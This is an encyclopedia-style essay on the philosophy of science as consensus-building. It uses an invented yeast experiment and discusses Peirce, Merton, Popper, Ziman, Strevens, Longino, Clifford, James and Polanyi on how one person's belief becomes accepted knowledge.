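# Science as Consensus-Building

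## How a private belief differs from an accepted result

Science as consensus-building is the view that a scientific claim becomes established when its author persuades informed sceptics, not when the author feels certain of it. On this view, researchers look for flaws in their claims before rivals find them, and the agreement they reach stays open to revision, unlike a belief held on faith. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that human judgement is fallible and so needs open criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), the philosophers Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper all made critical exchange between people central to testing claims to knowledge.

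The view that science is consensus-building has rivals. Some philosophers and historians hold that science advances through people who stick to their convictions. Others think that a good enough reasoner could weigh the evidence alone, without having to persuade anyone. Some sociologists hold that scientists negotiate their agreements, and that professional interests and politics influence the outcome. The dispute is about how one person's belief becomes something a whole field relies on.

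### From the bench to the textbook

In an invented example, a yeast biologist named Ines Moreau adds a trace of manganese to the broth she uses to grow a common strain. She heats the cultures to 50 degrees for ten minutes and finds that 30% of the cells survive, compared with 12% without the manganese. Two more runs give similar numbers, and by that evening she is convinced that manganese helps the yeast survive heat.

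Moreau's colleagues are the first people who can reject her result. At the weekly lab meeting, one asks whether the manganese flasks sat at the cooler end of the water bath. Moreau doesn't know. She spends a week swapping the flasks around, and the gap narrows to 27% against 14%. At a conference, strangers raise other objections, including that the salt may have changed the acidity of the broth, and that the acidity protected the cells. She runs a control for that too.

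The researcher then sends a paper to a journal. The editor may reject it the same day. Otherwise the editor passes it to two or three specialists, whose names the author often never learns, and they advise the journal to publish, ask for more work or decline. In this process, called peer review, reviewers judge originality and significance as well as whether the methods are competent and suitable, so they can advise against publishing a sound result that they find uninteresting. They normally judge the written report and do not repeat the experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2013 survey of research on peer review by Lee, Sugimoto, Zhang and Cronin found documented bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige. It also found that reviewers often disagree and lean towards conservative judgements.

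Once a result is published, anyone with a water bath can test it. Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. Another laboratory usually does this, with small changes in the conditions, because a real effect should survive a new batch of broth and a different experimenter. Suppose a group in Osaka tries and sees no effect. The claim could be wrong, or the Osaka broth could already have held enough manganese to protect both sets of cells. The two groups exchange recipes, the Osaka group removes the manganese from its broth, and the effect appears.

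Popular accounts of science emphasize replication, but researchers often skip it. They take many results on trust, including reports of failed replications. John Ioannidis and his collaborators have shown that researchers rarely attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Single studies also depend on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that each specialist in a large physics experiment relies on work they cannot evaluate, so no participant fully understands the evidence for the result. Still, when researchers do attempt replication, it can clearly separate what some of them believe from what their field accepts. Advocates of cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion in simple apparatus near room temperature, were convinced that their experiments had worked. Other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the effect, and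 the field did not accept it.

Most results are tested through use rather than deliberate replication. A laboratory that wants hardy yeast for other work adds manganese, and if the cells die it stops, perhaps without telling anybody. Citation is a weaker sign, since an author can cite a paper without having tested it, or in order to criticize it. After some years a review article lists manganese among the known protectants, and a textbook gives it one sentence without naming anyone. By then the field has reached a consensus without a vote, meaning that nearly all the researchers competent to judge the claim agree on it, so they build on it and no longer argue about it. A specialist or two may still dissent, and a better experiment could remove the sentence from the next edition. The strength of such an agreement as evidence depends on how people reached it. Moreau was as sure on the first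 evening as she is now, and the difference is that many other people have since looked for a flaw.

### Belief, credence and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and philosophers express this firmness as a credence, a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means the person thinks the two equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief connects credence to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, so she should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open.

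Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a credence should move when new evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A credence of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

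Suppose a reader of Moreau's paper starts with odds of 1 to 4 that manganese protects yeast, then hears that another laboratory has repeated the experiment and seen the same effect. The reader thinks a replication would succeed 80% of the time if manganese protects yeast, and 10% of the time, through luck or error, if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. Multiplying 1 to 4 by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a credence of about 0.67. If the replication had failed, the ratio would have been 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 18.

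A claim that starts out improbable enough can remain improbable even after strong evidence supports it. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Bayesian Updating* (2022) give the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A patient's odds of having the disease start at 1 to 199. A positive result multiplies those odds by about 50, which raises them to only 1 to 4.

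By the same arithmetic, a sceptic takes longer to persuade than an enthusiast. A sceptic who puts the odds of Moreau's claim at 1 to 100 moves to 8 to 100 after one successful replication, and still thinks it very unlikely. Two more replications of equal strength bring the odds to roughly 5 to 1 in favour. This holds only if the sceptic agrees about the likelihood ratio and the replications are independent. If all three laboratories bought broth from the same contaminated batch, the second and third successes count for much less.

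Accepting a claim means treating it as a basis for work and argument, whether or not one believes it. People have more voluntary control over acceptance than over belief. They can decide to stop inquiring, act as though the matter is settled, and reopen it if new evidence appears. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often rely on theories they do not think are literally true. People can also believe a claim without accepting it. In an example from Michael Bratman, someone believes that a ladder is stable but refuses to accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

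Both attitudes appear in the yeast case. A biologist in another city, with a credence of 0.4 in the manganese effect, may still add the salt because it costs almost nothing and everyone she compares results with adds it. On her first evening, Moreau believed something that nobody, including her own laboratory, had yet accepted. Consensus is mainly a matter of acceptance, because others can see what people build on but cannot inspect a colleague's credence.

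### Peirce's four ways of settling belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce offers an explanation of why a person who is already sure should care what anyone else thinks. He begins with psychology, describing belief as a habit that shapes how a person will act, doubt as an irritation, and inquiry as the struggle to end that irritation. He concludes that the only object of inquiry is to settle opinion. People may think they also want a true opinion, but a firm belief satisfies them whether it is true or false.

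The quickest way to settle a belief is to pick an answer and cling to it. Peirce called this tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce would not call such people irrational, and he granted that their calm might be worth more to them than the trouble their errors cause. But he thought the method would fail in practice because "the social impulse is against it." The tenacious person meets others who think differently, and in some saner moment it occurs to him that their opinions are as good as his, so he loses confidence in his own.

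The problem then is to settle belief for a whole community. Under the method of authority, a state or priesthood teaches official doctrines, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and terrifies dissenters into silence. Peirce ranked this method far above tenacity and credited it with some of the grandest buildings in Egypt, Siam and Europe. Its weakness is that no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will notice that people in other countries and centuries have held very different doctrines, and that they hold their own only because they happened to be brought up with them.

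A gentler method, which Peirce called the a priori method, lets people talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which he took to mean whatever they find themselves inclined to believe. He found its best examples in metaphysics. Plato thought it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Someone else might prefer Kepler's scheme, which fitted the spheres to the regular solids, and neither preference gives people who hold the other a reason to change their minds. Inquiry then becomes something like taste, which changes with fashion.

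Tenacity, authority and inclination fail for the same reason. Under each method, a belief comes from people, whether from one person's will, a government or a shared leaning. Once believers see that a rival belief also comes from people, they have no ground for preferring their own, and their doubt returns.

Peirce's solution was science, which he described as a method that lets our beliefs be caused by "some external permanency", something our thinking cannot affect. Its basic hypothesis is that real things exist whose characters do not depend on anyone's opinion, and that they affect our senses according to regular laws, so anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion. Because the external thing must be able to affect everyone, Peirce dismissed a mystic's private inspiration as another form of tenacity. He also noticed that science is the only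 one of the four methods that a person can apply wrongly. Anything a tenacious person does to shut out contrary views is correct by the standard of tenacity, but a researcher can follow rules that further investigation would show to be wrong.

Peirce's argument has gaps. The philosopher Bruce Hauptli (2014), in teaching notes on the essay, sees a tension between Peirce's claim that settled opinion is the sole aim of inquiry and his closing advice to choose science because people wish their opinions to agree with the facts. Hauptli also asks whether the method of science produces true beliefs or merely fixed ones. Peirce anticipated this question, answering that investigation has never cast doubt on the existence of real things, that nobody can sincerely doubt it, and that science has had great success in settling opinion. The last point is his best evidence, but a method could settle opinion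 without finding the truth. His account of why the other methods fail is also a prediction about human psychology that need not hold for everyone. Someone who avoids disagreement carefully enough may keep to the method of tenacity for life, and Peirce himself expected the method of authority always to govern most of mankind.

Ordinary science relies on authority more than Peirce's scheme suggests. A student believes the textbook sentence about manganese because a teacher assigned the textbook, and so does nearly every biologist outside the speciality. Peirce's distinction between authority and science still holds because a doubter can buy the salt, heat the yeast and get a result that doesn't depend on who she is. The distinction is weaker where nobody ever runs the test.

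### Faith

Peirce used the word "faith" for the tenacious person's state of mind. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, gave a more exact account, which covers both religious faith and faith in a friend or a car. On her account, a person has faith in a claim when she takes a risk on it, in the sense that some other act would serve her better if the claim were false. She must also prefer to commit before examining further evidence rather than wait for it. Finally, she must care whether the claim is true, and her evidence must leave the question open.

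A husband with faith in his wife's fidelity does not hire a private investigator. If someone hands him an envelope that he knows will vindicate or incriminate her, he does not open it to decide whether to stay. In another of Buchak's examples, Ann and Erin both have a credence of 0.9 that Dan will keep a secret. Ann simply tells him one, while Erin asks a third party about him first. Only Ann acts on faith, though both women have the same evidence and both tell Dan a secret.

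Faith in this sense is a commitment to a claim that does not wait for further evidence. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, added that the commitment persists when some evidence goes against the claim. Faith does not require believing the claim more strongly than the evidence supports. Buchak considered that idea and rejected it, partly because few people could knowingly think that the evidence warrants one degree of belief while holding another. A faithful person may still look for evidence. For example, a committed churchgoer may search the historical record on the resurrection to convince a friend, as long as her own churchgoing does not depend on what she finds.

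Moreau would have acted on faith if she had chosen to commit her next five years to manganese before hearing from Osaka. Researchers take such risks when they choose projects, but they cannot ask the rest of the field to accept a result on faith.

Buchak's account of faith is one of many, and Katherine Dormandy, Daniel Howard-Snyder and Daniel McKaughan have all criticized the restriction it places on inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith*, philosophers disagree even about whether faith is a state of mind or an act. Calvin called it a firm and certain knowledge, while Aquinas placed it midway between knowledge and opinion. Others treat it as a venture beyond the evidence that requires some kind of doubt. Religious believers also argue from evidence. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, for example, has used Bayesian probability to defend Christian belief. Reflective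 believers ask whether they are entitled to their faith, and the theist traditions have a particular reason to ask, which is the fear of idolatry, or giving one's deepest devotion to something that does not deserve it.

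## The case for organised criticism

People who defend science as consensus-building think that a community can get reliable results if its members criticize one another, even if researchers are as attached to their ideas as churchgoers are to their faith. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes supports this view with a history of how scholars have explained the authority of science. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most attributed it to the character of the "man of science", and one purpose of bodies such as the Royal Society was to identify the men whose word deserved trust. The French philosopher Auguste Comte then attributed it to method, which he defined as reasoning founded on observation.

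In a Scientific American column, *If You Say 'Science Is Right,' You're Wrong*, Oreskes argues that scientific knowledge is "fundamentally consensual", and that we should trust it largely because of how a community examines a claim before agreeing on it. She thinks neither a shared method nor practical success is a good enough reason. No single method belongs to all of science, because methods have differed between disciplines and changed over time. The Ptolemaic system, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, both made successful predictions, but scientists now reject them. Oreskes quotes the philosopher Helen Longino, who granted that Galileo, Newton, Darwin and Einstein had extraordinary minds but held that "what made their brilliant ideas knowledge were the processes of critical reception".

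### The argument

Stated as an argument, the view has four steps:

1. Every researcher is partial, and draws conclusions with the help of background assumptions, which are beliefs, often unnoticed, that link data to a hypothesis.
2. Critics who do not share an assumption can see it.
3. To win those critics over, the researcher has to produce evidence that they would accept.
4. A claim that survives this process has better support than its author's conviction could show.

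There is strong evidence that scientists are partial. In "Human Frailty", a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens reports that scientists funded by soft-drink makers were five times more likely than others to find no connection between sugary drinks and obesity, and that those funded by cigarette companies were seven times more likely to find that second-hand smoke does no harm. Partiality has other causes too. The physicist Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, left out many measurements that looked wrong to him while claiming to have included them all.

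Likelihood ratios make the last step of the argument more exact. On her first evening, Ines Moreau would have felt just as sure about manganese if the cool end of the water bath had kept her yeast alive. Her certainty was about as probable whether she was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not persuade anyone. Suppose that any reader approves a sound claim 90% of the time. The author's friends also approve an unsound claim 90% of the time, but a hostile critic approves one only 30% of the time. A friend's approval has a ratio of 1 and a critic's has a ratio of 3, so approval from three independent critics turns even odds into odds of 27 to 1. But if all three critics share the assumption that hides the flaw, they will miss it just as the friends do, and their approval will be no stronger as evidence.

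So the argument needs critics who really differ from the author and a reason why the author must answer them. Its defenders disagree about how science supplies these.

### Merton's norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) tried to explain how an institution can get honest work out of people with mixed motives. He wrote when Nazi scientists were contrasting "Aryan" physics with the physics of Jews. He described four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by, both because the norms help to extend knowledge and because scientists believe they are right.

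The norm of universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria set in advance, regardless of the claimant's race, nationality, religion or class. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia devised by the German chemist Fritz Haber, who was born Jewish. Merton used "communism" to mean that findings belong to everyone, so discoverers keep only the credit and have a duty to publish. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired the genius of the chemist Henry Cavendish but thought him selfish for keeping important discoveries to himself.

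Organised scepticism, the norm closest to the argument above, requires scientists to suspend judgement on a claim while they examine it by evidence and logic. It applies even to matters that a church or a state would rather protect, so Merton expected science to come into conflict with both. It also depends on the other norms, because nobody can test a secret result and a test means little if the tester has already condemned the claimant for his nationality.

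The remaining norm, disinterestedness, allows for selfish motives. Merton accepted that scientists might work from curiosity, ambition or a wish to help humanity. He thought science was distinctive in how it controlled these motives, because research takes place under "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts" and a scientist who cheats can expect trouble. He credited this policing, rather than any special virtue in scientists, for what he took to be the near absence of fraud.

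Merton was too optimistic about fraud, because scientists' policing of one another works only where somebody checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which critics took 12 years to debunk. Later researchers have also found scientists breaking the norms in other ways, but Merton argued that scientists can affirm a norm even while breaking it. During the First World War, scientists on each side accused the other of nationalist bias and dishonesty. The charge of bias makes sense only to people who think nationality ought not to matter, so in his view even the offenders were affirming the norm of universalism.

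### Popper on refutation and rivals

Merton described why scientists submit to criticism, and the philosopher Karl Popper offered a theory of what that criticism should do. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes the claim. Popper concluded that scientists cannot prove a general theory and should look for the observations most likely to refute it. A theory that passes a severe test gains what he called corroboration, which is a good reason to rely on it for now. One of his examples was Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount, since observers could have measured a different amount.

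In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem identified a difficulty with refutation: an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. If a prediction fails, the physicist learns that there is at least one mistake among the theory, the instruments and the assumptions behind them, but not where it is, so a determined theorist can always blame the instruments. Duhem thought that scientists resolve such cases by "good sense", but this does not help when two scientists' good sense leads them to opposite conclusions. Oreskes observes that Popper's own account has a similar gap, because somebody has to judge which tests are severe and how many are enough.

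Popper argued that science depends on scientists criticizing one another. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happen to match the findings of real scientists. Popper denied that this would fully be science, because only Crusoe could check his results or correct the prejudices that came from his own history. In a 1961 lecture, he said that scientific objectivity is the social result of friendly rivals criticizing one another and does not come from the impartiality of individual scientists. A theorist may therefore keep blaming the thermometer for a failed prediction, because rivals have good reason to test it.

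Scholars disagree about how much weight Popper gave to this idea. Oreskes reads him as an individualist who credited progress to the bold person who doubts a claim and finds a way to refute it. In her view, he paid little attention to institutions and disliked anything that sounded like Marxist collectivism. Longino (2001), in *The Fate of Knowledge*, thinks he wavered between treating criticism as a matter of logical relations between theories and observations, which any competent person could work out alone, and treating it as a contest between scientists. The Crusoe example counts against a purely individualist reading, but Longino's main complaint still stands. Many different chains of assumptions can connect a theory to a set of data, and Popper did not explain how a community comes to follow one and neglect the rest.

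According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wanted criticism to eliminate false theories, whereas Mill expected it to improve them as well. The yeast case fits Mill's view better, because the objections to Moreau's first result led her to a smaller and better-supported effect.

### Ziman and public knowledge

In *Public Knowledge* (1968), the British physicist John Ziman defined science by its goal, a rational consensus over the widest possible field. The Turkish philosopher Talip Kabadayı explains in *John M. Ziman'da "Kamusal Bilgi" ya da "Bilim"* that Ziman meant more than published knowledge, since anyone with enough money can print and distribute an observation. A scientific claim has to go through a period of critical study, in which competent and disinterested people test it, and it has to be convincing enough for almost everyone to accept. Like Popper, Ziman used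 the example of Robinson Crusoe, who he thought could perhaps have technology, art and religion on his island, but not law or science.

Ziman drew on his experience of how physicists learn their trade. Doctoral students learn by imitation under an experienced supervisor and take no course in formal logic. Their examiners may question whether certain measurements are reliable or ask what the thesis adds to the field, but they do not ask whether physics is ultimately true. The student is learning what it takes to convince physicists. *An insider's view on science and society. Re-reading John Ziman* (Vara, 2006) recounts that Ziman compared science to a stock exchange in a 1960 article that became the basis of the book. He wrote that the value of a theory depends on the price that other scientists will put on it, not on the genius of its discoverer.

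Ziman distinguished claims that could win agreement from claims that have won it. *John Ziman and post-academic science* lists "consensibility" and "consensuality" among his key concepts. A claim is consensible if its author has stated it clearly enough for a competent reader either to agree or to raise a definite objection, and consensual if competent readers do agree. Moreau's claim became consensible when she wrote down her recipe, temperatures and survival rates, well before anyone in Osaka accepted it. Nerlich (2013) describes the physicist Alan Cromer's use of Ziman. For Cromer, consensibility is what separates science from nonsense.

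Under this distinction, a lone dissenter can be doing science. Researchers owe their colleagues a claim that others can assess, but they cannot owe them agreement, because they do not control it. A consensus can also be wrong, and Ziman had a case in mind.

Early in the twentieth century Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had drifted apart, citing the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and the similar plants and animals of the southern continents. The leading geologists knew little about the geology of the Southern Hemisphere and deferred to a Cambridge mathematician, who had concluded from earthquake records that the Earth's crust was too rigid for this. After the Second World War, studies of magnetism in rocks produced new evidence, and a younger generation of geologists accepted the theory. Ziman thought that geologists could have found much of the other evidence for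 drift 50 or 60 years earlier, without any new technique, if they had looked.

This story partly supports the case for organised criticism, since the consensus did give way to evidence. But that took half a century, which shows how much the case depends on critics who differ from one another. Most geologists relied on the same calculation about the crust, so their agreement was little further evidence for it.

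### Strevens's iron rule

In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens argues that partisan scientists produce evidence their opponents can use because of what he calls the iron rule, which requires scientists to settle their arguments by empirical tests. A test between two hypotheses is an experiment or observation with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain and the other cannot. The rule governs only official argument, in places such as journals and conference papers. In private, scientists may believe a theory because it is beautiful, fits their religion or will make them famous, but they must leave those reasons out of their official arguments.

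Strevens regards the rule as unreasonable in one respect. A theory's beauty or its fit with a wider philosophy might be a clue to its truth, and a sensible person would normally use every clue. He thinks science gains from excluding such clues because people who can win an argument only by testing will put enormous effort into small, tedious measurements. These measurements build up into a public record that people with opposite convictions can use.

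Strevens describes an observation that shows both sides of this. In 1919 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse. Newton's theory implied that the Sun's gravity would shift starlight passing its edge by 0.87 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), while Einstein's implied 1.74. Eddington wanted Einstein to be right because he admired the theory's mathematics and because, as a Quaker and a pacifist, he hoped that a British confirmation of a German theory would help head off a boycott of German science.

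The expeditions brought back three sets of photographs. Two cloudy plates from the island of Príncipe gave a figure of about 1.61. Seven sharp plates from a four-inch telescope in Brazil gave about 1.98. Eighteen plates from a second telescope in Brazil, designed for photographing stars, gave 0.86, almost exactly Newton's value.

Under the iron rule, Eddington and his colleagues could publish the time, exposure and measurements of each plate, and they did so carefully, including for the plates that favoured Newton. They could also argue that the 18 plates deserved little weight because the Sun had heated the mirror unevenly and blurred the images, since another astronomer can examine a claim about what caused the marks on the plates. They could not write that Einstein's theory was too beautiful to be false, or that Europe needed reconciliation. Those reasons could lead Eddington to plan an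 expedition, but he could not offer them as grounds for believing its result.

The rule did not make Eddington's use of the data impartial. As Strevens points out, blurring alone gives no reason to expect an error towards Newton's prediction. The four-inch telescope gave a figure well above Einstein's, so Eddington needed errors in opposite directions to make both Brazilian telescopes agree with the theory. The American astronomer W. W. Campbell wrote in 1923 that the logic of the situation did not seem "entirely clear". But Eddington had powerful allies, including the Astronomer Royal, and later accounts left out the 18 plates.

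The rule proved useful later, because the tables and the plates still existed. When astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the 18 plates in 1979 with a modern machine, they got about 1.55, much closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's. Eddington's judgement about the plates turned out to be sound, though his published reasons were weak. The iron rule ensures that critics have evidence to examine, but not that anyone will listen to them, and the doubters in 1919 had less influence than Eddington did.

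### Longino's four conditions

Longino has given the fullest account of what a community owes its critics. Her *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) starts from the point that a hypothesis always goes beyond the data, so some background assumption has to connect them. The survival of Moreau's yeast is evidence about manganese only if the flasks were equally hot. *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, by the philosopher K. Brad Wray (1999), explains that this view puts Longino between two older camps. The logical positivists hoped that formal rules could determine which data support which hypothesis. Holists such as the historian Thomas Kuhn, as Longino reads them, held that a theory shapes its own evidence so thoroughly that the evidence cannot persuade a supporter of a rival theory. Longino thinks that rivals read the same data differently because they bring different assumptions,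 but that they can state those assumptions separately and argue about them.

Social and political values can enter science through such assumptions. Some assumptions have no evidence behind them at all, and Longino sees only one protection against a community's adopting them out of mere preference, which is criticism from people who do not share them. She sets four conditions for criticism that can turn opinion into knowledge:

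1. The community has public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time because of it. Longino calls this uptake.
3. Critics and authors can appeal to standards that everyone knows.
4. Members have equal intellectual authority, except that a person can lose it by failing to engage with criticism. Longino calls this tempered equality.

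Merton's universalism forbids scientists to reject a claim because of who made it. Longino goes further and wants all relevant points of view represented in the discussion. Scientists from similar backgrounds could follow all of Merton's norms and still overlook an assumption they share.

A nineteenth-century dispute shows what the conditions can add. Louis Pasteur held that mould grows in boiled broth only if germs reach it from outside, while Félix Pouchet held that life could arise there spontaneously. In 1860 Pasteur exposed 20 flasks to the clean air of a glacier on Mont Blanc, and only one grew mould. Pouchet repeated the experiment in the Pyrenees, and life appeared in all eight of his flasks. The French Academy of Sciences twice convened a committee to judge the dispute. According to Strevens, Pouchet withdrew both times after finding that the judges were on Pasteur's side.

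Pasteur was right, so the unfair committees did not lead biologists to the wrong answer. But they did not examine why anything had grown in Pouchet's flasks. Pouchet had used hay, while Pasteur had used a yeast broth. Both men had assumed that boiling sterilised their flasks, but hay carries bacterial spores that survive boiling, as biologists established in the 1870s. A committee that took Pouchet seriously would have had a reason to question whether boiling was enough.

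### Objections to Longino

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, objected that Longino's view leads to relativism. If knowledge is whatever comes out of a community's approved procedures, he argued, then truth amounts to a kind of acceptance. Wray replies that Longino neither defines truth as acceptance nor requires knowledge to be true. She counts a representation as knowledge if it has withstood criticism from many perspectives and people can use it successfully. Scientists also express knowledge in models, such as the wire model of the DNA molecule, which is neither true nor false. But on this definition a theory can be literally false and still count as knowledge, as Newton's theory of gravity might, and many philosophers will find that unacceptable.

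Miriam Solomon objects that Longino relies too much on individuals. Solomon thinks a community can reason well even if its members do not, because stubborn people may keep alive a theory that explains data its rivals cannot. Wray answers that by Solomon's standard nobody can tell whether a choice was rational until the results are known, whereas a researcher can ask today whether she has answered her critics. That is a practical advantage of Longino's conditions, but it does not show that communities get better results by following them.

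In 2005, Solomon and Alan Richardson asked what evidence there is that communities meeting Longino's four conditions do better science than others. Longino can reply that they misunderstand her purpose, because she offers the conditions as part of what it means for a community to justify a claim. Someone deciding how to run a research institute will still want evidence. Wray cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, whose work suggests that decentralised university systems respond better to criticism and new ideas than centralised ones do. This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence for the conditions because it concerns how universities are organised.

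Alvin Goldman argued that Longino's condition of equality of authority is a mistake because some people know more than others, and that she tacitly admitted this by limiting it to "qualified practitioners". Wray replies that the condition is meant to prevent a group from producing agreement through political or economic power or by shutting out dissenters.

Goldman's other objection is harder to answer. Creationists who believe the Earth is less than 10,000 years old could set up their own journals and conferences, agree on standards, treat one another as equals and revise their papers in response to one another's comments. They would seem to meet all four conditions, and Longino would have to call their conclusions knowledge.

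One reply is that communities must also answer criticism from outside. Creationists who answer only other creationists have excluded the critics most likely to find their mistakes, and if their estimate of the Earth's age never changes, whatever geologists say, there is no uptake of criticism on the point that matters. Geologists also keep creationists out of their journals, but they have answered the creationists' arguments and have revised their own estimates of the Earth's age many times. Longino has another reply, since she also requires the content of knowledge to conform to the thing it describes, and the claim that the Earth is young does not conform to the rocks. This reply works, but it concedes part of Goldman's position, because a conclusion must then fit the world as well as come from good procedures to count as knowledge.

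The requirement of uptake raises the question of when a field may stop answering its critics, which Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín examined in 2014. If scientists must always respond to every critic, a persistent opponent can use up their time, and companies have paid for doubt for that reason. Longino's answer is tempered equality, under which critics who ignore replies lose their claim to further ones. Intemann and de Melo-Martín doubt that such rules can separate useless dissent from useful dissent. In practice the majority decides whether a critic has ignored a good reply or has rightly found it unconvincing, and a critic who rejects the field's standards may be the only person able to see what is wrong with them.

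Wegener's case supports their doubts. He went on defending drift after most geologists thought the Cambridge calculation had answered him, so under the rule of tempered equality they could have claimed the right to ignore him. They would have been justified in spending their time on other work, because no field can reopen every question every year, but they were wrong to treat the question as closed for good. The physicist Steven Weinberg once described the consensus behind a scientific theory as "culture-free and permanent", and Oreskes's column in Scientific American lists the consensus that continents were fixed among the counterexamples. Geologists had mostly stopped arguing about drift and had to start again when the magnetic measurements arrived.

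## The case for conviction

Alfred Wegener never persuaded most geologists that the continents move, but he was still defending the idea when he died in 1930. Critics can only test a claim if somebody cares enough to put it forward and keep defending it while the evidence is thin. Some philosophers and historians conclude that a field whose members believed only what the evidence already supported would abandon good ideas too early.

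### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

The English mathematician William Clifford made the classic argument against early belief in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. Clifford's general rule was that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient ...".

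Clifford also argued that nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold one, can investigate a question as fairly and completely as someone in real doubt. This was his reply to the objection that the shipowner could have felt certain about the ship and still had her inspected, and it applies directly to research.

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that we have two duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford had noticed only the second. A person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but learns nothing either. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He thought that temperament, not evidence, decides how much error a person will risk for the sake of truth.

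James defended early belief only where the evidence cannot settle a question and the person faces what he called a genuine option, meaning that both answers seem possible to her, she cannot avoid choosing, and the stakes are high. In some of his best examples, believing something helps make it true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects no help from the others. If every passenger believed that the rest would rise with him, they would all resist.

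Whether manganese protects yeast does not depend on what Ines Moreau believes. James accepted that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he wrote that a scientist can nearly always wait before deciding. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis and gets no clear answer has lost only the year. So James's famous defence of faith does not apply to accepting scientific results.

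James's case for conviction does apply to discovery. He thought science would be far less advanced if people had not passionately wanted to confirm their own ideas, and he had no patience with the investigator who doesn't care how an experiment turns out. He thought the most useful investigator combines an eager interest in one side with "an equally keen nervousness lest he become deceived". This is a claim about what motivates people and sharpens their attention, and James gave almost no evidence for it. He also thought that science had turned the nervousness into a method of verification, which means that partisans can propose ideas and others can use the method to judge them.

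### Commitment as part of the craft

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, made a bolder claim in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He thought that nobody could do research without commitment, because so much of a scientist's knowledge is skill that she cannot put into words. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into the fall, along a curve that depends on their lean and speed. Few could state the rule, and learning it from a book would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also described a medical student listening to specialists discuss chest X-rays. At first she sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them. After weeks of listening she begins to see the lungs, but she has to trust the specialists before she can judge whether they are right.

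Polanyi thought that experienced scientists rely on the same kind of judgement when they decide which awkward results to worry about. The American physicist Dayton Miller reported in 1925 that thousands of measurements showed the Earth moving through the ether, an effect that Einstein's theory of relativity ruled out. Most physicists kept the theory and assumed that someone would eventually find Miller's mistake. Polanyi approved, although no rule of method required it. Thirty years later, Robert Shankland and his colleagues traced most of the effect to small temperature differences in Miller's apparatus.

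For Polanyi, commitment differs from private preference because a committed scientist claims that something is true for everyone, and so has a reason to persuade others. As a young man, he failed to persuade most chemists of his theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which conflicted with the accepted view of the forces between atoms. Einstein and Fritz Haber criticized it in person, and chemists mostly ignored it for decades, even after the physics had changed in its favour. Polanyi still thought that the scientific community had to be able to overrule personal conviction. In 1963 he wrote that his colleagues had been right to hold him to the prevailing view, since journals could not work without that kind of discipline.

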